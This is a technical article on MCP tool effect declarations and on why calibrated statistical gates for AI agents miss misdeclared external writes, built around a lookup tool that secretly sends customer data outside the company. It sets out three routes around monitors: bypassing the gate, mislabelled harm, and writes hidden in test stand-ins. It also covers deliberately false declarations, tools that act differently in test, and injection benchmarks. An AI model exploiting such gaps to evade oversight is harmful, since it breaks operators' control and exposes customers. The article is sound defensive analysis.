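# Effect declarations for AI agent tools: why statistical admission checks miss misdeclared external writes, and how to detect them

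## Tool calls, side effects and the declarations that describe them

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act, such as by searching a database, editing a file, sending a message or paying an invoice. The model only produces text, so it acts by writing a tool call, a structured request for the surrounding software to run a named function with given arguments. Some tools only fetch information, while others make changes, which programmers call side effects. An effect declaration is a machine-readable statement of what a tool reads, changes or sends, and whether the change can be undone. The software around an agent uses these declarations to decide which calls may run without human review, so one wrong declaration can let a harmful call pass every check that relies on it.

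The side effects that matter most here are external writes, which are changes that a tool call makes outside the agent's own workspace, such as sending a message, making a payment or altering a record in another company's system. An operator can restore a copy of a file that a coding agent wrecks in its own workspace, but can't take back an email once it has reached a stranger's inbox.

### From the model's request to a change in the world

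Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an interface that lets servers offer tools to agents. As a running example, suppose a company runs a customer-support agent over MCP, and one of its tools is called `lookup_customer`. An employee asks the agent which subscription a customer has.

Before any call, the agent's runtime requests a list of tools from the tool server. The runtime is the software that receives the model's tool calls, checks them and carries them out; MCP's documents call it the "client". Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the current specification, describes each entry in the list as containing a name, a schema for the arguments, usually a plain-language description, and optional annotations about the tool's behaviour. The model receives the list, picks `lookup_customer` and writes a request containing the customer's number. The runtime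 can then refuse the call, prompt the employee for a decision, or forward it.

If the runtime forwards the call, the server runs its own code, which fetches the customer's record from the company's database. The code also posts the customer's details to an outside marketing service, which stores them as a new entry. The server then returns the record, the runtime passes it to the model, and the model answers the employee's question correctly.

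The model chose only which tool to call and what arguments to pass. The runtime controlled whether the request went out. The server's operator decided what the code did, and the marketing service's operator decides how long the details stay in its database. The runtime handled only the request and the result, and the marketing service appears in neither, so someone who read the agent's complete transcript afterwards would find only a successful lookup.

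The specification sensibly recommends that a human always be able to deny a tool call, but an employee deciding whether to approve `lookup_customer` can judge it only by its name, its arguments and what its author wrote about it.

### MCP's four annotations

A runtime usually can't inspect the code on someone else's server, so it relies on declarations. An agent's effect catalogue is the set of declarations for all its tools. StackOne, a company that connects agents to business software, maintains such a catalogue. Its *MCP Tool Annotations* (2026) describes an `effects` field on every action, with values such as read and write. The company derives the standard MCP annotations from this field.

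The protocol's March 2025 revision introduced those standard annotations. There are four, all optional booleans. A March 2026 post on the Model Context Protocol blog lists their defaults and gives an example of how a runtime might use each one.

| Annotation | Meaning when true | Assumed when unset | Example of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool does not modify its environment | false | Skip the confirmation dialog |
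| `destructiveHint` | The tool may make destructive changes, not just additions | true | Show a warning first |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the call with the same arguments has no further effect | false | Retry after a failure |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool may interact with an open-ended set of outside entities | true | Treat the output as untrusted content |

A runtime that follows the pessimistic defaults must treat a tool with no annotations as one that writes, destroys, has an additional effect each time a call is repeated, and reaches the outside world. The protocol's July 2026 revision changed much else but not the four hints. The type reference for the Python toolkit, Model Context Protocol's *mcp_types*, gives the same defaults and states that `destructiveHint` and `idempotentHint` apply only to tools that aren't read-only.

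MCP's four boolean annotations leave out parts of a full effect declaration, including where data goes and whether anyone can reverse the change. Sending an email adds a message and overwrites nothing, so an honest author could set `destructiveHint` to false on a tool that sends one. The annotations also describe the tool as a whole rather than each call. One of the specification's sample tools, `execute_sql`, runs whatever database query it receives, so a single set of hints has to cover both a harmless query and one that deletes a table. The group now reviewing MCP's annotations plans to discuss whether runtimes should evaluate some of them at the time of the call.

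Suppose the author of `lookup_customer` set `readOnlyHint` to true, `destructiveHint` to false, `idempotentHint` to true and `openWorldHint` to false. These values accurately describe the database lookup, but not the whole tool. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, the reference for the C# toolkit, states that read-only tools don't create, update or delete data "in any system", which includes a marketing service even if it isn't part of the tool's "environment". To describe the tool truthfully, the author would have had to reverse every value except `destructiveHint`.

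How much weight should a runtime give to these values? Officially they are hints, and the specification obliges runtimes to treat them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. This was a compromise. During the original review Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked what use a runtime could make of a flag that it knew it couldn't trust, and another reviewer, Basil Hosmer, wanted runtimes to ignore annotations from untrusted servers altogether. The protocol kept the hints and left each runtime to judge the server. The rule deals reasonably well with strangers. It does much less about `lookup_customer`, which may well run on the company's own server, written by a colleague whom everybody trusts and who forgot about the marketing integration. (A signature on the declaration would only prove who wrote it.)

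### What a declaration decides

Declarations are most commonly used to decide whether a tool call needs the user's approval. *The Writes Mode* (Vaughan, 2026) describes the order of checks in the "writes" mode of Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent. A tool with `destructiveHint` set to true always prompts the user. Otherwise, a tool with `readOnlyHint` set to true runs immediately, and any other tool prompts. Because `lookup_customer` is misdeclared, it runs immediately instead of prompting the user.

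When a connection fails partway through a call, the runtime must decide whether to send the request again. Setting `idempotentHint` to true declares that repeating the call is harmless. A read-only tool hardly needs this hint, since reading twice changes nothing. The July 2026 revision made this decision more frequent. According to the changelog from Model Context Protocol (2026), a runtime can no longer resume a broken response stream over HTTP and must re-issue the lost request with a new request ID. If the server finished the first `lookup_customer` call before the connection dropped, re-issuing it sends the details to the marketing service a second time, and no shared request ID links the two calls.

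Declarations also govern which calls run in parallel. The documentation for Anthropic's Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, advises developers to set `readOnlyHint` to true on tools without side effects so that Claude can call them in parallel. Codex CLI does something similar, and Vaughan's *MCP readOnlyHint in Codex CLI* (2026) describes the time this saves users as a good reason for tool authors to annotate their tools. But authors get the speed-up whether or not the label is accurate. Anthropic's documentation also warns that clients shouldn't rely on the hints for security decisions, and running calls in parallel can be a security decision even when it doesn't look like one. If an agent makes ten parallel calls to `lookup_customer`, ten customers' details can leave the company before anyone has looked at the first result.

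The most demanding use of effect declarations is running a call ahead of time. *SPECMEM* (Song, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that speeds up agents by guessing their next tool call. It retrieves a similar call from the same user's history and offers it as a draft, which the model can verify in one pass, faster than it could write the call piece by piece. A runtime can save still more time by executing the drafted call before the model has finished verifying it. If the draft turns out to be wrong, a tool that only reads will have wasted some work, but a tool that transfers money will already have sent it.

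Song and colleagues attach a flag, `safe_to_speculate`, to each tool's declared schema. The flag is true for tools that only read or have no side effects, and for calls whose effects the system can buffer or compensate for afterwards. It is false for calls with irreversible effects. Only tools with a true flag may run before verification.

They tested the rule in a simulation with 14 unsafe tools and 7 safe ones, on streams of 400 calls, scoring each wrong irreversible action by severity from 1 to 10. Executing every accepted draft produced 124 wrong irreversible actions, with a severity-weighted total of 800. Executing unsafe drafts only when the retrieved call closely resembled the new request cut that to 40 actions and a total of 255, but some of the 40 were of the highest severity. Similarity is a poor guide because a stale draft can closely resemble the correct call, and in replays of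 benchmark queries some wrong drafts had similarity scores as high as 0.9995. Gating on the declared flag brought both figures to zero, but about 41 correct drafts per stream had to wait for verification.

The comparison is convincing evidence that declared effects are a better basis for this decision than confidence. The weighted cost of zero is less convincing. Song and colleagues acknowledge that it holds by construction and that the gate relies on correct annotations. The scoring relies on them too, since any tool with its flag set to true has a severity of zero. If `lookup_customer` were added to that simulation with its flag set to true, a wrong draft would send the marketing service the details of a customer nobody had asked about, but the weighted cost would stay at zero.

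Song and colleagues also argue that idempotency is the wrong test for early execution, because a mistaken deletion is still a loss even though deleting a file twice leaves the same state as deleting it once. Fareed (2026), in *Cost-Aware Speculative Execution for LLM-Agent Workflows*, admits a step for early execution if it is free of side effects, idempotent, or staged behind a barrier that holds its effects back until the guess proves right. The two positions are closer than they look, because Fareed's idempotent case requires the wrong early call and the corrected later call to end in the same final state, as when both write to one record under a fixed key. MCP's `idempotentHint` covers only repeated calls with the same arguments, and a wrong guess generally has different arguments from the corrected call. A runtime that took the hint as permission to run a call early would therefore be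 misreading it.

### The soundness condition

All four uses rest on an assumption that Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, write down exactly. Their subject is agents that change after a user has authorised them, by acquiring new tools or memories for instance. A monitor outside the agent's control checks each action *a*. Req(*a*) is the set of effects that the monitor has verified the action to request. Eff(*S*, *a*) is the set of effects the action really produces when it runs in state *S*, where the state takes in the model, its tools, its memory and the stage of the task. The monitor's view is sound if

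Eff(*S*, *a*) ⊆ Req(*a*).

In words, nothing happens that the monitor didn't have on its list. From this Zhang and Zhang prove that an agent can't exceed what its user allowed. The user fixes a ceiling *B*, the authority active at any moment, *P*, lies within *B*, and the monitor admits an action only if Req(*a*) lies within *P*. Hence

Eff(*S*, *a*) ⊆ Req(*a*) ⊆ *P* ⊆ *B*.

The proof also needs every protected effect to pass through the monitor. Its second and third inclusions compare sets that the monitor already holds, so a program can check them perfectly. The first inclusion is a claim about the world, and Zhang and Zhang treat it as an obligation that some other mechanism must meet. Their candidates include intercepting system calls, routing tools through proxies and analysing code for its effects.

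A runtime that fills in Req(*a*) from its effect catalogue can admit a call whose actual effects exceed the agent's permissions, *P*. Suppose the company allows the agent to read records but not to transmit them. For `lookup_customer`, the catalogue gives Req(*a*) = {read a customer record}, but the call produces Eff(*S*, *a*) = {read a customer record, send customer details to the marketing service}. The monitor compares Req(*a*) with *P* and correctly follows its rule in admitting the call, even though *P* does not allow the agent to send customer details.

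A system's trusted base is the set of parts that must be correct for its safety guarantee to hold, because nothing else checks them. Zhang and Zhang keep the trusted base small by trusting the monitor but not the model, the tools or any generated code, all of which may be hostile. If the monitor takes its list of effects from a tool's declaration, the trusted base also includes the declaration and whoever wrote it.

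A declaration is dangerous only if it omits effects. One that lists too many still satisfies the condition and causes only some needless prompts and delays.

### How a declaration comes to list too little

A misdeclared write is an external write that a tool's declaration omits or describes as something less serious. Misdeclared writes have different causes, which call for different remedies.

Omission is the simplest misdeclaration, and its danger depends on how the catalogue treats a blank. Many MCP servers ship without annotations, and a runtime that applies the pessimistic defaults will, if anything, be too restrictive. In a catalogue that lists effects one by one, a missing entry counts as no effect. Whoever declared `lookup_customer` may have described the lookup and not thought of the marketing call.

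An understated declaration includes a write but describes it as milder than it is. If the tool's author had declared that it appends a line to an internal usage log, the declaration would include a write, but a private and harmless one. In MCP, setting `destructiveHint` to false on a tool that overwrites records is the same fault.

Some declarations were accurate when written but have since become outdated. Zhang and Zhang point out that an unchanged wrapper may call a different remote implementation. In one of their constructions, which is similar to `lookup_customer`, someone replaces a local test runner with one that also reports to a remote collector. MCP lets servers notify runtimes when their list of tools changes. But if a developer only adds the marketing call to the code behind `lookup_customer`, the list stays the same, so the server has no change to announce.

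A false declaration can also be a deliberate lie. The MCP post acknowledges that the operator of an untrusted server can set `readOnlyHint` to true on a tool that deletes the user's files. The runtime can't distinguish a lie from an oversight, because both arrive as the same four values. A forgotten marketing call will usually run in a test just as it does in production, but someone who means to deceive can write a tool that makes the call only when it has real customers to report.

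## The case for statistical admission checks

An operator who can't read the code behind every tool can still measure how often an agent's actions turn out badly. A statistical admission check allows an action, a tool or an agent update when sampled evidence bounds its rate of recorded harm, meaning harm labeled in the evaluation data.

These checks require much less than the soundness condition, which has to hold for every action an agent takes. The operator doesn't have to prove anything about the model or explain why it fails. Most of the checks below build on conformal risk control, a general method for choosing a cautious enough threshold. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues developed it for prediction problems in vision and language in *Conformal Risk Control* (2024). Unlike a prompt telling a model to be careful, the method provides a guarantee that holds for the number of examples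 the operator actually has, not only in the limit of infinite data. It also lets the operator decide how much harm to tolerate, with a tighter limit for a bank than for a music player.

### A calibrated threshold for each action

*CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to agents that operate a phone by tapping, typing and swiping. The agent proposes an action, and a separate model called the Guardian gives it a risk score *s* between 0 and 1. If the score is at or below a threshold *τ*, the action runs. Otherwise another model recommends aborting, asking the user to confirm, or having the agent reconsider.

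To set *τ*, the operator collects *n* past proposals. Each has a score *s*ᵢ and a harm label *ℓ*ᵢ, which is 1 if running the action would be harmful and 0 if not. The loss for proposal *i* is

*L*ᵢ(*τ*) = *ℓ*ᵢ × 1{*s*ᵢ ≤ *τ*},

where the last factor is 1 if the threshold lets the action run and 0 if it doesn't. Only a harmful action that runs counts as a loss. Raising *τ* lets more actions through, so the loss can rise but never fall. For a tolerated rate *α*, CORA uses the largest *τ* that satisfies

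(*L*₁(*τ*) + … + *L*ₙ(*τ*) + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ *α*.

The next action's label is not yet known, so the formula adds 1 to the numerator to cover the worst case and uses *n* + 1 in the denominator to count that action.

Suppose the operator has 999 calibration actions and tolerates a rate of 1%. The denominator is 1,000, so the numerator can be at most 10. The unseen action counts as one of those, so at most 9 of the calibration actions that would run can be harmful. If 40 of the 999 are harmful, the operator can raise *τ* past the nine harmful actions with the lowest scores but must stop before the tenth. With fewer than 99 calibration actions, no threshold can meet a 1% target, because the 1 added for the unseen action is already more than 1% of the denominator.

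The bound holds even if the Guardian scores actions poorly. If it scores harmful actions no higher than harmless ones, the tenth harmful action turns up early and the threshold is set so low that most actions are blocked, which makes the agent less useful.

The bound requires exchangeability, which means that reordering the calibration cases and the future case must not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one source satisfy this condition. If a phone agent is used with a new set of apps after calibration, the condition may not hold. Feng and colleagues suggest reweighting the calibration data for such shifts, but they don't claim that this restores the full guarantee.

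The proof is short. Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues (2026), in *G-CARB*, give a version for a fixed list of candidate thresholds:

1. Put the *n* calibration actions and the future action in one pool. For each action *i* in the pool, choose a threshold *τ*ᵢ from the other *n* actions by the formula above.
2. The formula has already assumed the worst about the action left out. At *τ*ᵢ, therefore, the losses of the whole pool add up to at most (*n* + 1)*α*.
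3. Let *τ*\* be the largest threshold at which the pool's total stays within (*n* + 1)*α*. No *τ*ᵢ can be larger than *τ*\*, and since losses never fall as the threshold rises, *L*ᵢ(*τ*ᵢ) ≤ *L*ᵢ(*τ*\*) for every *i*.
4. Adding these up, the losses of the left-out actions total at most (*n* + 1)*α*, so their average is at most *α*.
5. Under exchangeability, the future action is just another left-out action. Its expected loss is therefore at most *α*.

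*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) splits the general argument into two steps. First, a loss that moves in only one direction makes the threshold stable when one case is left out. Second, this stability gives the bound.

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) notes that the expectation averages over the calibration data as well as the future case. An operator with an unlucky calibration sample can therefore end up above *α*. The formula also bounds harmful executed actions as a share of all *proposed* actions, although Feng and colleagues describe a setting of 1% as ensuring that, on average, no more than 1% of autonomous actions are harmful. If only half the proposals run, the harmful share of those that run could be 2%. On their benchmark's harmful tasks, 4.37% of all steps were both harmful and executed, while 5.34% of executed steps were harmful.

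Their main test of the calibration used 1,075 held-out cases and a 5% target for executed harm, the share of all cases in which a harmful action ran. The procedure chose a threshold of 0.952, at which 89.95% of actions ran and executed harm was 2.42%. Fixed thresholds from 0.5 to 0.9 produced less harm (0.56% to 1.86%) but let fewer actions run, so calibration let the agent use more of the 5% allowance, as intended. In another experiment, on the model that handles rejected actions, executed harm at the same threshold was 5.67%, which is over the target. More actions ran in that experiment (93.30%), so some rejected actions may have run after review, which the calibration doesn't cover.

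An operator who wants to limit harm among the actions that run can use a stricter rule. *CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) bounds the average severity-weighted harm among executed actions, and the bound holds with a stated probability rather than on average over calibration sets. The method adds a safety margin of √(ln(*K*/*δ*)/(2*m*)) to the measured harm, where *K* is the number of candidate thresholds, *δ* is the accepted chance of error and *m* is the number of calibration actions that would run. It uses only one action from each task because actions within a task depend on one another.

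In a simulation with 40,000 calibration records, the margin was about one percentage point, which is large relative to the risk being certified. The rule could certify a target of 1.4%, where the true risk was only 0.35%, but it couldn't certify the lower targets tested.

### What a clean test shows

Sometimes a tester uses a batch of test runs to decide whether to admit a whole agent or tool. The standard method is the Clopper–Pearson bound, which *Available Guardrails* (2026) describes as the largest error rate consistent with the errors observed. The tester chooses a confidence level, computes the bound and admits the agent or tool if the bound is below the tolerated error rate.

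With no failures the calculation fits on one line. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *N* independent clean runs is (1 − *p*)ᴺ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper limit:

*U* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*N*).

For 300 clean runs, *U* is 0.99%. If the true failure rate were higher than that, 300 runs would include at least one failure more than 95% of the time. A single failure would have raised *U* to about 1.6%. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) calculates that getting *U* below 0.1% takes 2,995 clean runs.

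Statistical admission checks are appealing because testers don't have to look inside the system. *CORE-RL* (2026) uses the bound to certify control policies trained by reinforcement learning, treating each policy as a black box and counting its failed episodes. The tester sets the confidence level, which limits how often the procedure may be wrong, and separately decides what failure rate to tolerate in use. A company could test its customer-support agent the same way in an afternoon.

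The runs have to be independent, though, and the tester has to fix their number beforehand. Someone who keeps testing until the result looks good enough needs a different method. Similar test cases are a less obvious problem. If one employee writes 300 customer questions from the same template, the agent may pass or fail them together, and the 300 runs then provide much less information than 300 independent runs would.

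### Counting harm over a whole task

Harm can build up over several actions. An agent might read a private certificate, copy a line of it into a note, and email the note to someone outside the company. Labels that judge each action separately may miss the leak. Even if the email is labeled harmful, dividing by the number of steps makes the problem look small. If every task takes 20 steps and ends in a leak, with no other harmful steps, the harm rate per step is only 5%. Yu and colleagues prove more generally that when tasks have at least 1/*α* steps, a per-step harm rate within *α* is compatible with harm in almost any share of tasks.

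Their remedy changes the loss but keeps the conformal method. Each calibration case is a whole task, or episode. A ledger records whether any of five kinds of harmful event has happened: a privacy leak, a financial action, an irreversible action, a social action or a security event. The loss becomes 1 at the first such event and stays there, even if the agent later repairs the damage. The gate scores each proposed call and ends the episode at the first score above the threshold. A higher threshold lets the episode run longer, so the loss still can't fall as the threshold rises, and the same *n* + 1 formula applies. Steps within an episode may depend on one another in any way, as long as the episodes are exchangeable, which is a much more believable assumption about agents than exchangeable actions.

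Yu and colleagues tested this on recorded runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which tool results contain planted instructions that try to redirect the agent. They used 984 episodes from each of two 14-billion-parameter models and split each set into calibration and test halves 200 times. With no gate, 13.3% of the Qwen2.5 model's episodes contained a harmful event. A gate calibrated to keep harm per step below 5% achieved a rate of 2.7%, yet 13.3% of episodes still contained a harmful event. Calibrating on the ledger with the same 5% limit reduced that share to 3.5%. The comparison is imperfect because the per-step gate used only the current call, while the ledger gate also used some history. Still, the per-step gate met its target without reducing the share of episodes with a harmful event, which is a good reason to calibrate on a unit other than the step.

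The "G" in G-CARB stands for a graph that selects which earlier records the scorer sees, by following links from private data to the outgoing call. On AgentDojo, the same number of randomly chosen records worked about as well, so the natural data support the ledger more than the graph. (The graph did help on tasks that the researchers constructed to need it.)

The gate also prevents a lot of useful work. With the random-records version at a 5% budget, the Qwen2.5 model completed 16.8% of its tasks before any handover, compared with 43.6% with no gate. At the same budget, the gate stopped nearly every episode for the Qwen3 model.

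### Separate limits for high-risk fields

Averaging can also hide harm within a single call. An agent paying an invoice may properly take the amount from an email, but it shouldn't take the account number from text an attacker has hidden there. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives each argument of a tool call a role, such as target (a recipient or account), credential, command or content. It counts an argument as violated when untrusted text changes its value against the user's intent.

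Let *p*ᵣ be the share of all fields that have role *r*, and *V*(*r*) the share of those fields that are violated and get through. The overall rate is the sum of *p*ᵣ*V*(*r*) over all roles. Keeping it below *α* guarantees only that

*V*(*r*) ≤ *α* / *p*ᵣ.

Targets made up about 12% of the fields in their data, so a 1% overall limit could allow violations in about 8% of targets if all the violations fell there. To address this, they calibrate a separate threshold for each role, using the same formula with only that role's fields and its own limit.

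On InjecAgent, another benchmark of planted instructions, a single 10% limit kept the overall violation rate at 2.9% but let through every attacked target field. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, a 10% overall limit allowed violations in 10.5% of target fields, while controlling each role separately allowed none. With a 1% limit on targets, separate control kept violations between 0% and 0.3% across six models. Thresholds that ignored roles either exceeded the limit, with violations reaching 21.2% in the worst case, or blocked so much that one model completed almost no tasks.

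Separate control has a drawback too, because agents complete fewer tasks under it. In replays of recorded runs, agents with no defence completed 35.1% of their tasks. Rejecting every flagged call reduced that to 9.9%, while replacing only the flagged values with trusted ones reduced it to 25.2%.

Rare fields are harder to certify and tend to be more dangerous. A role with *n*ᵣ calibration fields can't support a limit below 1/(*n*ᵣ + 1), and no calibration sample contained more than 22 credentials. All six models together supplied about 91, but a 1% certificate at 95% confidence needs roughly 300 clean cases. Rahman and colleagues estimate that their data could support a limit of about 3%. They pooled credentials with targets and commands to get a 1% certificate, and acknowledge that it covers the pool rather than credentials alone.

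### Gates for changes to the agent

Agents also change after an operator has tested them, and some now propose changes to their own prompts and tools. An operator comparing a new version with the old one will want to look at each result as it arrives and stop once the answer is clear. The Clopper–Pearson bound doesn't allow this, but an anytime-valid test does, because its error guarantee holds whenever the operator decides to stop.

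ZayxShawn (2026), in *PACE*, applies such a test to agents that rewrite their own prompts. The usual rule is greedy: keep any change that raises the score on a small test set. After hundreds of attempts on the same questions, many changes will have won by luck. PACE runs both versions on the same questions and ignores every question that both get right or both get wrong. The evidence *E* starts at 1. Each time only the new version is right, *E* grows by half, and each time only the old version is right, *E* halves. In symbols,

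*E* ← *E* × (1 + *λ*(2*w* − 1)),

with *w* = 1 for a win by the new version, *w* = 0 for a loss, and *λ* = 0.5. This is a bet on the new version at even odds. If that version is really no better, the bet doesn't make money on average, and a result called Ville's inequality limits the chance that *E* *ever* reaches 1/*α* to at most *α*. For *α* = 5% the new version has to reach 20, which takes eight wins in a row, or more wins if there are losses along the way.

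ZayxShawn tried this on small Qwen2.5 models solving school mathematics problems. The starting prompt contained one deliberately harmful instruction, so removing it was a real improvement, while the other candidate changes were of doubtful value. The greedy rule accepted three or more changes per run, and 30% to 42% of them brought no gain on fresh questions. PACE accepted only the real improvement. In another experiment, no large improvement was available and the model's answers varied at random. The greedy rule then accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, at least 72% of them false, while PACE averaged fewer than one. The guarantee applies to each candidate separately, so a run that tests 100 worthless candidates at the 5% level could still accept five of them on average.

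Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, addresses that problem in a system called SEA by dividing a fixed total error budget *δ*₀ among an unlimited series of changes. The *k*-th confirmed change receives

*δ*ₖ = *δ*₀ / (*Z* *k* log²(*k* + 1)), with *Z* ≈ 3.39,

and all the shares together add up to exactly *δ*₀. With a total of 5%, the first change gets about 3.1% and the second about 0.6%, so later changes need increasingly strong evidence. The gate runs the old and new versions on the same tasks and calculates a cautious lower limit on the gain in reward. It then subtracts an allowance for how far the change itself shifts the results, and accepts the change only if what remains is no worse than a small tolerated loss. When the evidence is too weak, the old version stays.

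The evidence for this design is limited. Sengupta left the gate out of the live runs because it took too long, so the reported gains on 52 software-repair tasks (from 24 to 28 solved with one model and from 29 to 34 with another) don't show whether it works. The statistical components have published proofs, but Sengupta acknowledges that it is unknown whether the guarantee still holds when an agent proposes its own changes and so alters the data the gate uses.

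Both gates test performance or regressions rather than side effects. A new version that solved more problems and also sent emails nobody had asked for could pass either one.

### Who decides what counts as harm

All of these methods assume that the loss is known. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) shows how to improve any valid rule of this kind. Its only stated assumption about the data is exchangeability, but it also starts from a "known loss". In practice, a person or a program has to supply the label used to compute that loss.

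| Source | What counts against the agent | Who or what supplies the label |
|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | A harmful action that runs | Human annotators, and a Qwen-3 model checked against them |
| Zhang and colleagues | A failed action, weighted by severity | A simulator |
| *CORE-RL* | A failed test episode | A failure function applied to each episode |
| Yu and colleagues | A ledger event anywhere in an episode | Fixed rules applied to tool calls, their results and tool types |
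| Rahman and colleagues | A violated field that gets through | A check of whether the field follows the benchmark's planted goal |
| ZayxShawn | An answer that is wrong where the old version's was right | The benchmark's answer key |
| Sengupta | A lower reward than the old version's | Software tests, some written by a language model |

Feng and colleagues' annotators saw the user's goal, the current screen and the proposed action. They were not allowed to use later events, so as to keep information about the future out of the training data. Their labels therefore record how harmful an action looked beforehand. One of the Qwen-3 model's prompts also includes an instruction to allow an action if the evidence is insufficient.

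Yu and colleagues' rules are based on what happened, as far as the record shows it. When a call carries out a planted instruction, harm is entered in the ledger only after a result confirms that the call succeeded, and the tool's type determines which kind of harm is entered. Those types come partly from tool metadata that the researchers fixed in advance. Nobody has independently checked the ledger for errors, and Yu and colleagues limit their guarantee to "declared" loss. A company that took its labels from an effect catalogue could use the same formula and would get a bound on the harm that the catalogue describes.

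## Why the statistical bound does not cover a misdeclared write

Suppose the company in the running example puts a calibrated gate in front of its customer-support agent, but `lookup_customer` is still labeled read-only and still posts each customer's details to the marketing service. Even if the gate's arithmetic is correct, the company can disclose customer data on a large share of calls. The wrong label can defeat the gate in three ways, any one of which is enough.

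### Three routes around the check

In the simplest case, a misdeclared write never reaches the gate. Checking every call takes time and interrupts users, so runtimes use declarations to choose which calls to check. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Developer mode*, ChatGPT asks users to confirm write actions by default and relies on `readOnlyHint` to identify read-only tools. It treats a tool without the hint as a write.

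OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a similar arrangement in Codex, which can ask for approval of app calls that "advertise side effects", but the declaration of `lookup_customer` advertises none. OpenAI's *Define tools* tells developers to base annotations on actual behaviour, and warns that annotations don't replace server-side authorization or confirmation for consequential actions. This advice is sound, but it depends on the tool's author knowing what the tool does, and the person who wrote `lookup_customer` had forgotten what it does.

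These products use confirmation prompts rather than statistical gates. But if an operator installed a calibrated gate at the same point, the same filter would limit its calibration sample to calls that the catalogue lists as writes, and the resulting bound would cover only those calls.

The proof by Yu and colleagues requires that the strictest threshold stop every call, so that its loss is zero. A call that bypasses the gate runs at every threshold. If the company recorded harm from such calls in its calibration data, and the harm was frequent, no threshold would meet the target. The procedure would then report failure, and the company would notice the problem.

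On another route, the call passes through the gate but gets a wrong harm label, because a program computed the label from the declaration. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, rely on declarations in this way. They built EffectWorld, a simulated office and online shop for training and testing small language models. Each tool has a declaration that classes it as pure (it only computes a result from its arguments), read, write or destructive. The declaration also lists the resources that the tool uses and marks whether the tool is idempotent. After a model attempts a task, a verifier replays its calls on a fresh copy of the simulated world and applies three rules:

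- Every destructive call must follow a proposal that the user confirmed.
- No non-idempotent write may be repeated.
- Every write must follow a read of the state that it changes.

The verifier needs no human labels or model acting as judge, so it is cheap to run and consistent. It counted 94 unconfirmed destructive calls by the original Qwen3-4B model in 498 tasks. On shopping tools absent from its training data, a fine-tuned version completed 83% of tasks, up from 74%, but made 24 unconfirmed payments, cancellations or refunds, up from 7. Success rates alone would have hidden this increase in unconfirmed calls.

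EffectWorld classes sending an email as destructive because recipients can't unread it. By that standard, `lookup_customer` is destructive too. If its author declares it as a read, none of the three rules applies, and the verifier records no violation however often the agent calls it. A separate check fails any task that changes something outside its goal. It would catch a supposed read that altered the simulated calendar, but not one that added an entry to a marketing database outside the simulation.

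Kovalenko and Redchych wrote the tools, the declarations and the world together, so their own declarations are probably accurate. The risk arises when someone applies the method to other people's tools. Kovalenko and Redchych also suggest using the verifier as the reward in reinforcement learning. A model trained that way with a misdeclared `lookup_customer` would get no penalty for disclosing customer details.

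Yu and colleagues' ledger would also miss the disclosure. It records a privacy leak when a marked private string that the agent read earlier appears in the arguments of a call to an external or financial tool. `lookup_customer` takes only a customer number, and its declared type isn't external.

Their gate's risk score also depends on tool types. Under their published weights, the first call of a session scores 0.14 if its tool is typed only as a source of private data, and 0.46 if the tool is also typed as external. For one of their two models, the median threshold at a 5% budget was 0.25, so omitting the external type would let through a call that the gate would otherwise stop.

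A bad score doesn't invalidate the bound as long as the harm labels are right. In one test, Yu and colleagues hid from the scorer every link between a private read and a later email, but left the harm labels alone. The gate then stopped none of the leaks, and measured loss rose from zero to 50%, the same as with no gate. That increase showed that the gate had failed. If the labels had also depended on the hidden links, measured loss would have stayed at zero.

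Finally, the test environment can hide the write. Companies usually calibrate their agents against stand-ins for outside services, to avoid paying real invoices or emailing real customers. There, `lookup_customer` posts the customer's details to a stand-in that stores nothing. Even an engineer who checked the marketing service's database after every call would find no new entry and would correctly label the call harmless, although the same call in production discloses a customer's details.

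A misdeclared write breaks the exchangeability assumption, because harm in the calibration calls and harm in future calls don't follow the same distribution. The company can't detect this in its records, since the arguments and results look alike in both sets of calls. Replaying old logs doesn't help, because a replay can only reproduce what the log contains.

Moving a tool can also make an accurate declaration false. Model Context Protocol (2026) describes `openWorldHint` as the hint that depends most on where a server is deployed. "External" may mean everything beyond the company's network for a server inside a company, but everything beyond the laptop for a server on a laptop.

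### The term that the check leaves out

All three routes have the same effect on the guarantee. Take a call at random from everything the agent proposes, including calls that skip the gate. Let *E* mean that the call executes, *H* that it does real harm, and *R* that the evaluation records it as harmful. A harmful call that runs is either in the record as harmful or not, so

P(*E* and *H*) = P(*E* and *H* and *R*) + P(*E* and *H* and not *R*).

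The first term on the right can't exceed P(*E* and *R*), which also includes harmless calls that the evaluation wrongly recorded as harmful. Therefore

P(*E* and *H*) ≤ P(*E* and *R*) + P(*E* and *H* and not *R*).

The rate of true harm is at most the rate of recorded harm plus the rate at which calls run, do harm, and are recorded as harmless. The threshold that Feng and colleagues calibrate keeps the recorded rate within *α* but does not limit the rate of unrecorded harm. A misdeclared write adds to the unrecorded rate whether the call skipped the gate, received a label computed from its declaration, or ran against a stand-in during calibration.

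Suppose `lookup_customer` accounts for 20% of the agent's calls, each of which discloses a customer's details, and no other tool does any harm. The company collects 999 calibration calls and tolerates a harm rate of 1%. About 200 of the calls are lookups, and all 999 have the label "harmless". At the most permissive threshold, the conformal formula gives

(0 + 1) / 1,000 = 0.1%,

which is well within the target, so the gate lets everything through. The company now has a correct 1% bound on recorded harm and an actual outside disclosure on 20% of calls. The 200 disclosures in the sample haven't used any of the harm allowance either. The gate could therefore admit nine calls from other tools that the company *had* recorded as harmful. And if answering an employee's question takes five calls, one of them a lookup, then every task includes a disclosure.

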